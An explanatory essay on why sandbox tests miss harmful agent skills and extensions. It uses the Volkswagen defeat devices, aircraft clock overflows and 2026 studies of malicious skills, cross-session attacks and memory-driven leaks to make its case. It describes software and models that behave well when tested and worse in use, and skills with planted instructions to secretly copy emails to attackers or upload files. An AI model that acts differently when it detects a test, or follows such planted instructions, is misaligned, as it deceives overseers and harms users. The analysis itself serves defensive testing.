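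The researchers could exclude several ordinary explanations. They checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They also ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's own instruments on the Passat, and the two readings for nitrogen oxides differed by less than 20%. Cold engines pollute more, but only the laboratory test included a cold start, which should have made the road figures lower. The Passat and the BMW used similar technology to clean their exhaust, and Thompson and colleagues suggested engineering reasons for the difference between the two cars, such as a catalyst that was too small.

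The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated the university's results and demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, the legal term for equipment that bypasses a car's emission controls. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes the device as software that detected when a car was undergoing the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. During normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

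The first notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the settlements eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, including larger models that emitted up to nine times the limit. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

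The laboratory's measurements were sound. The university's report gives the Jetta's figure as an average of two runs and the Passat's as an average of three, and the runs agreed closely. More runs would have given a more precise estimate of the cars' emissions in the laboratory, but no information about their emissions on the road. Similarly, if an extension hides its harmful behaviour whenever it runs in the sandbox, repeating the test there will not reveal it.

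The argument about the extensions P and Q takes a stronger form here. Let P again be harmless, and suppose that Q can observe some difference between the sandbox and a user's computer:

Q(i, e) = P(i, e) if e is the test environment

Q(i, e) = something harmful if e is a user's computer

Q now does damage on every input instead of just one, for every user, and still passes every test. A clean test run is evidence against this only to the extent that the extension cannot tell the test environment from a user's. Koi reports similar behaviour in ShadyPanda's altered add-ons, which became harmless when somebody opened the browser's developer tools, the panel a researcher would use to watch them.

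The other results from the road show why a difference between test and use doesn't prove that anyone is cheating. The BMW stayed close to the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the hilly one. The regulators' case did not concern BMW. Climbing a steep road makes different demands on an engine than the official schedule of speeds does. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on. If the researchers had tested it only on those stretches, they would have found no excess emissions, even on a real road.

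### How sandboxes differ from users' computers

Most differences between a sandbox and a user's computer arise from the tester's need for safety and speed. Liu and colleagues, for example, blocked outgoing traffic, which kept any stolen data inside the sandbox but also prevented remote servers from answering. If the report skill asked for exchange rates in such a sandbox, it would follow its instructions for a failed download, so the log would record how the skill behaves when the website is down. An extension that downloads its harmful program from a server would get nothing, although the tester could still see the attempt and ask what it was for. Zenity allowed the remote programs to download and so recorded them collecting credentials, but a tester who does this has to make sure that a harmful program can't reach anyone else's systems.

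A more realistic sandbox is not always better at revealing harm. Under the instructions in the Paperclip copies, the agent was to open the altered setup document only if Paperclip was missing or had to be started. A conscientious tester might have installed Paperclip first, because people who want a Paperclip skill are likely to have it. The agent might then never have opened the document, whereas in a bare sandbox without Paperclip it would have had a reason to. Some users had Paperclip and others didn't, so no single environment could have represented them all.

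The copies also depended on one another. The planning and agent-management skills sent the agent to a general Paperclip skill, which pointed to the altered setup document. Somebody who tested the planning skill without the other folders would have found only a page of harmless instructions and a broken reference. The Next Web describes another skill that replaced one of Claude's built-in skills with an imitation. After that, a request to the built-in skill would have gone to the imitation, even though the user had tested the original and found nothing wrong.

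A language model that runs the skill may also notice the difference between a test and real use. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed a hacking scenario and reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, a clean run may be due to that caution rather than to anything about the skill.

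### What pinning and realistic tests can fix

Pinning deals well with one problem, a package that changes after the test. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have received version 1.0.16. Agent skills give some of this protection by default, because installing one means copying its folder. Somebody who copied a Paperclip skill on 8 July and never updated it should still have the harmless documents. To keep the benefit, the user also has to pin all direct and indirect dependencies and make sure the tested version is the one that runs.

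But if a developer fixes a security hole in the charting library, users who have pinned the old version still have the hole. Automatic updates exist largely for this reason, though ShadyPanda's add-ons show the danger of accepting them without a check. The usual compromise is to test each new version before moving the pin to it. Visual Studio Code's marketplace does part of this for its users. According to Microsoft (2025), it runs its sandbox test on every incoming package, and security engineers review any that the test or a later rescan flags. A check like that would have had a fair chance of catching the extra line in postmark-mcp. Koi complained that the browser marketplaces reviewed add-ons on submission but did not monitor them afterwards.

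Pinning also does nothing about content that stays on someone else's computer, including whatever runs on a remote tool server. A user can pin every file in one of ShadyPanda's altered add-ons, and the add-on will still download a new program every hour. Limiting what remote content can do to the extension helps more. If the report skill's script accepts nothing from the exchange-rate website except a number within a plausible range, the website can supply a wrong number but not a program. If the host gives the skill no network access, remote content can't reach it. These limits are harder to set for an agent that reads whole web pages, because a page may contain instructions that the agent then follows.

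Realistic test environments address the other problem, the gap between the sandbox and the user's computer. A tester can add ordinary files, plausible accounts and a set of commonly installed extensions, allow controlled network access, and run the skill with the same model that its users have. This catches many accidental failures, such as the report that ends up on the shared drive, if the tester thinks to include a shared drive. It also gives an extension or a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the tester can't copy every user's computer, and shouldn't put a company's real passwords in a sandbox to find out whether an extension will steal them.

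The university solved this by measuring the cars on the road instead of simulating it. Testers can do the same for extensions by recording what they do on the computers where people use them, with real accounts and current versions of everything. This removes the gap between test and use, but the extension is already in use by then. That delay matters more for extensions than it did for cars, because a few more drives in a polluting Jetta added little to the harm it had done, while an extension can do its harm by sending off a password once.

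## What if the harm appears only after long use?

Even if the user pins the package and all its libraries, and the user's computer starts out as an exact copy of the sandbox, that computer will change with use. When the test ended, the sandbox was a few minutes old and its output folder held perhaps one report. A year later, the user's computer shows a different date and holds hundreds of reports, along with notes from earlier conversations. These differences could trigger harmful behaviour that never appeared in the sandbox.

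### Time, counts and sequences

The simplest long-term trigger is a date or a length of time. Suppose the report skill's script saves space by deleting drafts more than 90 days old. In a new sandbox every draft is minutes old, so the script deletes nothing. On a user's computer the script starts deleting drafts in the fourth month, and the user may still need them.

A trigger can also be a count, or a quantity that builds up. Suppose the script numbers reports with three digits, so that after report 999 it starts again at 001 and overwrites the oldest one. Someone who makes one report every working day would take about four years to reach that point, but an office that makes 20 a day would take ten weeks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar incident in which real agents kept storing large email attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working. Each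 action was valid on its own, and the agents had no record of how much they had stored in total.

Other triggers are sequences of events, often spread over several sessions (separate conversations with the agent). For example, in March a user asks the agent to save reports in the team's shared folder, and the agent makes a note of this. In May the user asks for a report on salaries. The agent follows its note and saves the report in the shared folder, where the whole team can read it. Either request would be harmless alone, and so would both in the opposite order.

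### Two clocks that failed

The electrical system of the Boeing 787 airliner had a fault that took eight months to appear. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described it in a directive in the Federal Register (2015). Each generator's control unit contained a software counter that would overflow, or pass the largest number it could hold, after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then go into a failsafe mode. The directive doesn't give the counter's size, but a contributor to *Stupid Software Errors*, a 2015 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, noticed that 248 days fits a common type of counter almost exactly. A signed 32-bit number can count to just under 2<sup>31</sup>. If it counts hundredths of a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, it overflows after:

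2<sup>31</sup> ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.55 days

The aircraft had four main control units, but if they had all been switched on at the same time, they would have been running equally long and would fail together, cutting off all alternating-current power, even in flight. Laboratory testing revealed the fault, apparently before it had affected any flight. A test that ended on day 247 would have found nothing wrong, and someone watching only the power supply would have seen no warning of the failure.

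The Patriot, a US air defence system, had a clock error that grew gradually. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer converted to seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The conversion therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second. An hour has 36,000 tenths of a second, so after 100 hours the error was:

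100 × 36,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The Patriot used the time to predict where its radar should next look for an incoming missile. GAO calculated how far off it would be:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. It looked in the wrong place for an Iraqi Scud missile and did not engage it. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

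The Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours at one site, and it would have tracked its targets in a one-hour test. But a short test could have predicted the failure if the tester had measured how far the search area shifted, as well as whether the system tracked its targets. Two weeks before the attack, the US Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, and the system can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, so tracking would fail after about 20 hours.

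Army officials corrected the software but did not use the data to work out this limit. They warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

These faults were accidents, but an attacker can add a delay on purpose. In 2020 somebody hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the code waited for up to two weeks before acting. Two weeks is about 20,000 times the 60-second limit in Liu and colleagues' tests of agent skills.

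### Why there are more histories than inputs

If a user can do ten different things with an extension, such as making a report, renaming one or changing a setting, ten tests are enough to try each action once in a new sandbox. But if the effect of an action can depend on earlier actions, the tester has to consider whole sequences. With ten choices at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) sequences. At one minute per sequence, trying them all would take 1.9 million years, and each further step would multiply that by ten.

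This count can overstate the problem, because many histories leave an extension in the same state. Suppose the report skill stores only a choice of five currencies and five page sizes. It then has 25 possible states, however long anyone has used it, and a tester could try all ten actions in every state with 250 tests. But the tester would have to know that the skill stores nothing else, and they can't learn that from clean runs. This shortcut also doesn't work for an agent that keeps notes in ordinary prose, since almost every history can leave different notes.

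A trigger may also depend on only a few of the steps. Suppose the harm requires three particular actions in a particular order, with any number of other actions in between. If each step is a random choice among the ten actions, a sequence of twelve steps has an 11% chance of containing the trigger, and a sequence of fifty has an 89% chance. Long random use is therefore a good way to find short triggers, but it will almost never find one that needs twelve exact steps in a row.

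The argument about P and Q applies however long a test lasts, because the harmful Q could behave exactly like the harmless P until the test ends and do damage afterwards. A trigger hidden in one rare spreadsheet might never affect anyone, but a time-based trigger would affect everyone who kept using the extension for long enough.

### Why agents are especially exposed

A language model does not remember past conversations on its own, so agents save notes and files for later. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps important facts in text files and a searchable database, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that an agent may later treat a stored passing remark as established knowledge. Anything an extension causes the agent to save can affect later tasks for which the user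 never meant to use the extension. Many tests can't detect this because, as *Momento* (2026) points out, they cover only a single session.

Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, tested pairs of malicious skills over two sessions. The first session could complete the user's task and do no harm, but leave a file that would influence the second. The researchers kept the files and started the second session as a new conversation. Across 270 cases, the attacks succeeded between 46.7% and 77.4% of the time, depending on the model. In just over half of all runs, the agent did the harm and also completed the user's tasks, so a tester who checked only the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong. The researchers built every case as an attack, so these figures don't show how common such harm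 is among ordinary skills.

Some agents also write new skills based on their past work, so the user's history changes the extension itself, and tests of the original copy are weak evidence about the later one. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 25 series of 21 tasks and kept only the agents' saved skills between tasks. Nine tasks in each series were malicious and the rest were harmless, including three in a new session at the end. The researchers had checked that an agent with no saved skills did the harmless tasks safely. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method that they tried saved unsafe skills, and 15 did harm in the final session.

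Skills can deteriorate without any malicious tasks. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), agents rewrote their skills over 30 rounds. The success rate fell from 39.9% to 26.7% for one model and from 52.9% to 40.2% for another. Worse performance isn't necessarily harmful. More than half of the loss came in the first round, so a tester could have noticed it early.

### Longer runs and faster clocks

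The most obvious remedy is a longer test. After the attack at Dhahran, the Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot to make sure that long running times caused no other problems. A month-long test can trigger harm that takes up to a month of use to appear, provided the other necessary events also happen during the test.

A tester with many computers can try many inputs at once, but this doesn't make any single run longer. If 248 machines each run for one day, none of them will reach the 787's overflow, which takes 248 days of continuous running. In the mailing-list discussion, Martyn Thomas asked whether someone had really run an eight-month simulation to find an error that static analysis could find in seconds.

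Counts are easier to reach than dates because a tester can work faster than a user. At one report a minute, a tester would reach the thousandth, and see the numbering go wrong, in less than 17 hours. Working faster helps less with quantities that depend on what real users do, such as the variety of notes in an agent's memory.

To check for harm that depends on the date, the tester can move the sandbox's clock forward. Running the report skill once for every day of the next ten years would take about 3,650 runs, or two and a half days at a minute each. This could catch a script that fails on 29 February. It could also catch the script that deletes old drafts, if the tester leaves a draft in the folder before moving the clock.

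However, changing the date does not affect every timer. The 787's counter measured how long the unit had been running, so a tester would have had to set the counter itself close to its limit, which requires knowing that it exists. Moving the date can also disrupt the test. Secure websites identify themselves with certificates that expire, so a sandbox set five years ahead may fail to connect to the exchange-rate website. And moving the date forward a year leaves the agent's memory empty, because nobody has used the skill in that time.

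### Saved states and repeated sessions

Another remedy is to start each test from a saved copy of a computer or memory that already has a long history. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find out whether ordinary use, with no attacker, makes agents less safe.

The researchers began with a simpler experiment. They gave an agent with memory 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and counted violations such as leaks of private information. The total rose over time, but it also rose for an agent with no memory. The emails had become more frequent and more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so the researchers couldn't tell from the totals how much of the increase was due to memory.

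The researchers then created records for an imaginary medical practice and an imaginary university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. They built a copy of the agent's memory for every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 requests, without letting it store the answers. They also gave the requests to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory. In one case a student asked about graduating in May 2024, and the agent confirmed December 2023, a date from an old message.

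The violation rate generally rose as the memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that relied on recent material. These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect, because the researchers chose requests that had caused violations in a pilot run. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the interactions changed the results for some designs but did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to have mattered more than its order.

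Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent with several models, in seven combinations. They gave each combination 20 ordinary programming tasks and filled its memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work. All seven exposed planted credentials more often as the memory grew, and none pointed out the problem. The size of the increase is uncertain because each of the 20 tasks accounts for five percentage points. Still, a tester who tried these agents only with an empty memory would have underestimated the risk for all seven.

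Saved states let a tester reach a long history quickly and repeat the same request at each stage. But they include only histories that somebody has built or collected, and real users' memories are full of private information. A copy of the user's files also leaves out a remote server's database and any counter inside a running program.

A tester can instead let the history build up over repeated sessions. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, report more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. They measured whether agents still remembered facts correctly, and did not test for harm. One memory system kept every conversation in full, yet its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50 with two of the models, because similar material had crowded out the right passages. The agent rarely said it didn't know, partly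 because the instructions discouraged this, so its answers gave little sign that anything was wrong.

At session 30 of some runs, Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that maintained the memory. Systems that kept the original text lost almost nothing, but one system that repeatedly rewrote its notes lost many more facts than in a matching run without the replacement. In the worst case, the difference was 64 percentage points. Testing the new model on a fresh installation would not have revealed this, because it would have had no old notes to lose.

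Repeated sessions are the most natural way to find harmful sequences, but they cover very few of the possible sequences. Even a million different twelve-step histories would be only a millionth of the 10<sup>12</sup> possible histories in the earlier example.

### Limiting the history instead

Restarting a system regularly may be easier than testing it for longer. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the 787's electrical power at least every 120 days, so that the counter would never reach day 248. It estimated that each shutdown would take an hour of work and cost $85 per aircraft. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software instead. Restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, but this could help only crews who knew they needed to do it.

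A host can similarly start every session with an empty memory and a fresh folder. If the reset is complete, each session starts with the same short history as the test. The agent would no longer have the note about the shared folder when the user asked for the salaries report. But the user would also lose every useful note and old report. A reset also doesn't stop the date from changing. A partial reset may not be enough, since the attacks Liao and colleagues studied worked even though each session began with a new conversation.

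A less drastic option is to check what the agent carries over. Liao and colleagues showed agents where saved files had come from and had a separate reviewer advise the agents before they acted, which cut the success rate of attacks from 69.5% to 10.9%. Mao and colleagues checked skills on OpenClaw when the agent saved them and again when it retrieved them, and harm in the final session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Such checks also need testing, because a standard filter on retrieved memories did worse than no filter in *MemRiskBench* (2026), which used 120 scripted episodes and five small models.

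## What have sandbox tests of real agent skills found and missed?

Rare inputs, outside changes and long histories can all prevent a test from revealing harm, but only experiments can show how often this happens with real extensions. In 2026, three groups published sandbox tests of agent skills that partly answer this question. Liu and colleagues searched two public registries for malicious skills. Pandey and colleagues compared the findings from reading skills' files with those from running the skills. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues tested a detector on skills that other people had already labelled malicious or benign.

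| | Liu and colleagues | Pandey and colleagues | Truong-Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills run | 4,287 | 6,306 | 140 in the final test |
| How the researchers chose them | Static analysis had found something suspicious | By popularity, whether or not anything looked suspicious | From public collections of labelled skills |
| Runs per skill | Three to five | Mostly one | One |

### From 98,380 skills to 157

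Liu and colleagues used static analysis to pick out 4,287 (4.4%) of 98,380 skills, then ran each one for at most 60 seconds. Their automatic filter found warning signs in 762 of these, and two reviewers confirmed 157 of the 762 as malicious.

One of the 157 skills was a calculator containing code that gave a remote attacker control of the user's computer. Another was an email skill that contained instructions for the agent to send blind copies to an attacker's address and not tell the user. A third was almost identical to a legitimate skill for making presentations, but three added lines made the agent run a script that uploaded the user's files. After Liu and colleagues reported the 157 skills, the registries' maintainers reviewed and removed them all, which is good evidence that the accusations were right.

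Of the 157 skills caught, 85 came from a single publisher, who had filled in one template with different brand names. A test that catches one copy of a template will probably catch the others, so the 157 skills represent at most 73 different attacks.

Running the skills cut the number that human reviewers had to examine from 4,287 to 762. But a warning sign during a run was still far from proof, because the reviewers did not confirm 605 of the 762. Most of the 605 were harmless tools that handle sensitive things in normal use, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

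A sandbox test can also catch a skill without revealing everything the skill can do. Nearly a fifth of the undocumented behaviours that Liu and colleagues found in the confirmed skills depended on some condition, so a test could catch a skill through one harmful behaviour while another stayed dormant.

### How many malicious skills did the sandbox miss?

After the test, 4,130 of the 4,287 candidates remained unconfirmed. Of these, 3,525 had shown no warning sign when they ran. The other 605 had shown one, but reviewers did not confirm them. To estimate how many attacks they had missed, Liu and colleagues had two researchers review a random tenth of the unconfirmed skills (413).

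The reviewers judged that 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that the 60-second runs did not activate. These included time delays, conditions that only certain computers would meet, and information stored over several sessions. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 1.9%, or about eight skills, were attacks that stored something in one session and acted on it in a later one.

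If the sample is representative, the 4,130 skills include about 3,850 with dormant triggers and 78 with attacks that need several sessions. Liu and colleagues call the skills with dormant triggers "dormant malware" in an appendix. If that description is correct, the sandbox missed 25 malicious skills for every one it caught.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with other statements in the same paper. According to another appendix, the unconfirmed candidates include an "unknown number" of dormant threats. If the reviewers had been sure that 93.2% of their sample was malicious, they could have estimated that number, because a random sample of 413 would give the share in the whole group to within about three percentage points.

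A second problem is that the reviewers found fewer benign skills than expected. Most of the 605 skills that showed warning signs were benign, and a random tenth of the 4,130 should include about 60 of the 605. The sample should therefore contain more than 30 benign skills from this group, plus any from the other 3,525. But the reviewers put only about 20 skills in their one benign category, security tools. Chance could explain part of the difference. It is also odd that the sample contained no ordinary harmless skills, since the search had looked for patterns as common as reading a stored setting.

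A third problem concerns precision, the share of flagged skills that are actually malicious. If all the skills with dormant triggers and all the multi-session attacks were malicious, about 4,084 of the original 4,287 candidates would be malicious, and the static search alone would have had a precision of 95%. Yet Liu and colleagues built the sandbox because they thought static analysis could not reliably distinguish malicious behaviour from ordinary functions.

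They also estimated that Cisco's Skill Scanner, a program that searches skills' files for suspicious patterns, had a precision of at most 1.1%. This estimate is probably too low, because they counted every flagged skill outside the 157 as a false alarm, including any that were dormant malware. But many of the alarms were clearly false. The scanner had flagged example commands in documentation, fake passwords in test files, and a standard function for searching text.

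Other researchers have also found that most static alarms have innocent explanations. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took 2,887 cases in which two static methods had both flagged a skill, and examined the software project that each skill belonged to. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two reviewers also checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign. The scanners differed from the search that Liu and colleagues used, and a well-hidden attack could fit into an innocent-looking project. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that 95% of the candidates in the other study were malicious.

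Scanners also disagree about which skills are suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. 8,402 skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

The 93.2% figure is good evidence that short runs failed to trigger suspicious code in most of the candidates, but much weaker evidence that the code was malicious, since no run had shown it doing harm. Harmless software also often contains code that runs only under certain conditions. For example, a skill might read a stored password only if the user has an account with a particular service, and a sandbox without that account would never reach that step.

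The share of malicious candidates that the sandbox caught depends almost entirely on how many of those dormant triggers were malicious. The sandbox caught 157 of about 235 malicious candidates (67%) if none of the triggers were malicious, and 157 of about 4,084 (4%) if all of them were.

Neither estimate covers the 94,093 skills in which the static search found nothing suspicious. Liu and colleagues ran only a small sample of these, for a separate check. Even if only one in 500 were malicious, that would be about 190 skills, more than sandbox testing confirmed in the whole study.

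Liu and colleagues also report that their method has a precision of 99.6%, which may sound as if it misses almost nothing. But precision takes no account of misses:

precision = correct accusations ÷ all accusations

Precision does not count missed skills, so a detector that correctly flagged one malicious skill and missed 4,000 others would have a precision of 100%. The test behind the reported precision also gives no information about misses. It used 150 benign skills and 150 malicious ones, and all the malicious ones came from the 157 that the sandbox had already caught. A skill whose harm had stayed dormant in the sandbox could not have been in the test set.

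The exact precision is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.6 false accusations per batch of 60 skills. Half of the skills in each batch were malicious, so the precision would be nearer 98%. This discrepancy matters less than the lack of information about undetected malicious skills, because human reviewers and the registries both checked the 157 accusations.

### Where reading and running disagree

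Liu and colleagues ran only skills that already looked suspicious, so their study can't show what a sandbox would find in the rest. Pandey and colleagues sampled 6,309 listings from two marketplaces and ran all but three, whether or not the files looked suspicious. Their sample left out the most popular skills, which already get plenty of scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone uses.

One language model read all the files in each listing, and for most listings another judged the record of the test run. The researchers checked each listing for "threats", which were signs of malicious intent, and "risks", which could expose the user to harm even if the author was honest. For example, it is a risk for an agent to be able to read private files, receive text from strangers and send messages out, because a stranger's text might lead the agent to send the files.

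| Which method flagged the listing | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Test run only | 33 | 708 |
| Total | 336 | 3,339 |

Static analysis flagged 303 listings as threats and the test runs flagged 44, but only 11 listings appeared in both sets. The other 292 that static analysis flagged were not necessarily malicious skills that the runs missed. About a third of the listings with any threat signal were security tools for attacking computer systems. The model that read the files could recognise such a tool from its description, but running one in a sandbox with nothing to attack may produce little behaviour for the judge to flag. Some of the other static flags may have been mistakes.

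The 33 threats that only the runs flagged are also uncertain. The runs flagged only three types of threat, and Pandey and colleagues already knew that two of them tended to produce false alarms. Human reviewers had not finished checking the flagged listings, so the study gives no precision figure for either method. The reviewers also read 140 randomly chosen listings that the scan had marked as benign and found no missed threats.

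Test runs contributed more to the search for risks, where they flagged 708 listings that static analysis had not. Of the 3,339 risky listings, 2,361 (71%) were flagged by only one of the two methods, partly because the methods are suited to different problems. Static analysis flagged 703 listings for using unchecked components from other developers, while the runs flagged one. A run is a poor way to check whether the author has pinned a library's version, because the library usually behaves the same either way. The runs did better at showing effects that spread beyond the part of the system that caused them, reporting these in 730 listings, compared with 526 for static analysis.

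The runs also exercised only a small part of what the skills could do. Half of the listings appeared able to use a shell, but only 518 were seen using one. The paper also gives 518 as the number of listings in which the agent read environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and the number whose files a stronger model analysed. If these are all the same listings, 518 may reflect how the researchers tested one batch rather than how often skills use a shell.

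Other records from the same runs suggest the true number is higher. Programs that run code in languages such as Python started during the tests of 1,448 listings, and programs that install software started during the tests of 1,105. An agent would normally start either kind through a shell. But even 1,448 is less than half the number of listings that appeared able to use a shell.

It is also unclear how much of the recorded behaviour came from the skills. Most listings had no control run, so Pandey and colleagues tried to filter out the agent's usual behaviour by ignoring any program or tool that appeared in at least half of all listings. This filter would miss something that the agent did on its own in a third of them, so some of the 708 risks flagged only by the runs may have nothing to do with the skill. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a more reliable method, which runs each task with and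 without the skill from the same starting point.

People reading the files found the clearest example of a miss, a group of listings with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's settings. None of the skills' other files mentions this script, so the agent never ran it during a test. A user who noticed it in the folder might still run it, and it would affect the agent long afterwards. The automatic static analysis had no rule for detecting such scripts either. Pandey and colleagues do not claim that the scripts are malicious, but the example shows how a package can contain consequential code that its ordinary tasks never run.

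Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner, employs three of the paper's five authors. No outside group has evaluated the scanner, and the company has not published its full instructions or scoring rules. Repeat scans gave the same verdict only 84% of the time. The paper discloses all of this, and its main finding about threats does not make the sandbox look especially good. But nobody outside the company can check the individual verdicts, so the counts are best treated as the number of skills its scanner flagged, which may differ from the number that are dangerous.

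### Does running a skill improve the verdict?

To count misses, researchers need skills they already know to be malicious. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 400 malicious and 300 benign skills from public sources. They used 560 to develop their detector and kept the other 140 (80 malicious and 60 benign) for a final test.

The detector was a group of language models that investigated each skill and gave a verdict. The models could see the skill's contents in every version of the test. Some versions added static evidence from searching the files with 58,674 general rules for spotting suspicious software. Others added runtime evidence from a single sandbox run of up to 300 seconds, or both kinds of evidence.

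| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static evidence | 28 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Contents and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the detector caught, so unlike precision it does measure misses. F1 combines the two in a single score from 0 to 1:

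F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With runtime evidence, precision was 0.93 and recall was 0.79, which gives an F1 of 0.85. F1 falls closer to the lower of the two figures, so a detector needs to do well on both to get a high score.

F1 can still mislead because it depends on the share of test skills that are malicious. A detector that called all 140 skills malicious would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.57, giving an F1 of 0.73. Models that saw only the skill's contents scored slightly lower than this. The benefit of runtime evidence is clearer from the counts. With it, the models caught nine more malicious skills and wrongly flagged 16 fewer harmless ones.

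When the models received static evidence without runtime evidence, they raised far fewer false alarms but missed 52 malicious skills instead of 26. One possible reason is that they ended their investigations sooner, since the median time fell from 320 seconds to 95. When the models also had evidence from a test run, static evidence helped them catch five more malicious skills, bringing the total to 68, without adding any false alarms.

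Truong-Le and colleagues also tried Cisco's scanner, which reads skills without running them, on the same 140 skills. In its default form it caught 73 of the malicious ones, five more than the full detector, but it also flagged 33 of the 60 benign ones. The two systems used very different models and amounts of computing power, so this isn't a clean comparison of reading with running. But it shows that a system with a sandbox can miss more attacks than a simple scanner, though the scanner raised many more false alarms.

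It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from running the skills. For safety, the researchers told the sandbox agent, Claude Opus 4.8, to treat each skill as untrusted, skip any dangerous step, and record what it had skipped and why. So some of the runtime evidence was a capable model's account of instructions it had read and refused to follow. Different models, from the Qwen family, gave the verdicts. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a second, careful reading by Claude rather than from anything the skill did. The researchers could have tested this by giving the Qwen models Claude's opinion of the files without a run, but they did not.

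One of the five false alarms shows that the oracle can give the wrong verdict even when the run works correctly. A skill for looking up research included its supplier's usual installation command and used a key for an online service. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour. But the final verdict was "malware", with a score of 92, even though the same report described the installation command as benign.

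The full detector missed 12 of the 80 malicious skills (15%), but this may understate the miss rate for skills with dormant behaviour. Half of the malicious skills in the whole collection came from *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Most of the malicious skills in that benchmark were written by a language model, and Guo and colleagues kept only those for which a sandbox test gave evidence of the intended attack. The test counted as evidence if the harmful behaviour occurred or if the agent recognised the malicious instruction and refused it. Of 3,757 artificial skills, 3,214 passed.

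This selection was a sensible way to make sure that the skills labelled malicious really were, but it removed artificial skills whose harm did not show up in a short test. Those are the skills another short test would be most likely to miss. Guo and colleagues were measuring how well scanners detect working attacks, so they had no particular need to include dormant attacks. The selection matters only if someone uses the same skills to estimate how much a sandbox misses.

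The labels on the benign skills in the test were uncertain in a different way. Two thirds of the benign skills in the whole collection came from a curated public list, and Truong-Le and colleagues did not independently check their security. If a few of them were malicious, some alarms counted as false were correct, and some skills that the detector passed were misses.

The detector would also produce many more false alarms in an ordinary registry than in this test, where more than half of the skills were malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or about one in 627. If the detector made errors at the same rates on those skills, and no others were malicious, it would catch about 133 of the 157 and wrongly flag about 8,200 harmless skills, and somebody would have to review everything it flagged.

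### Why nobody knows the miss rate

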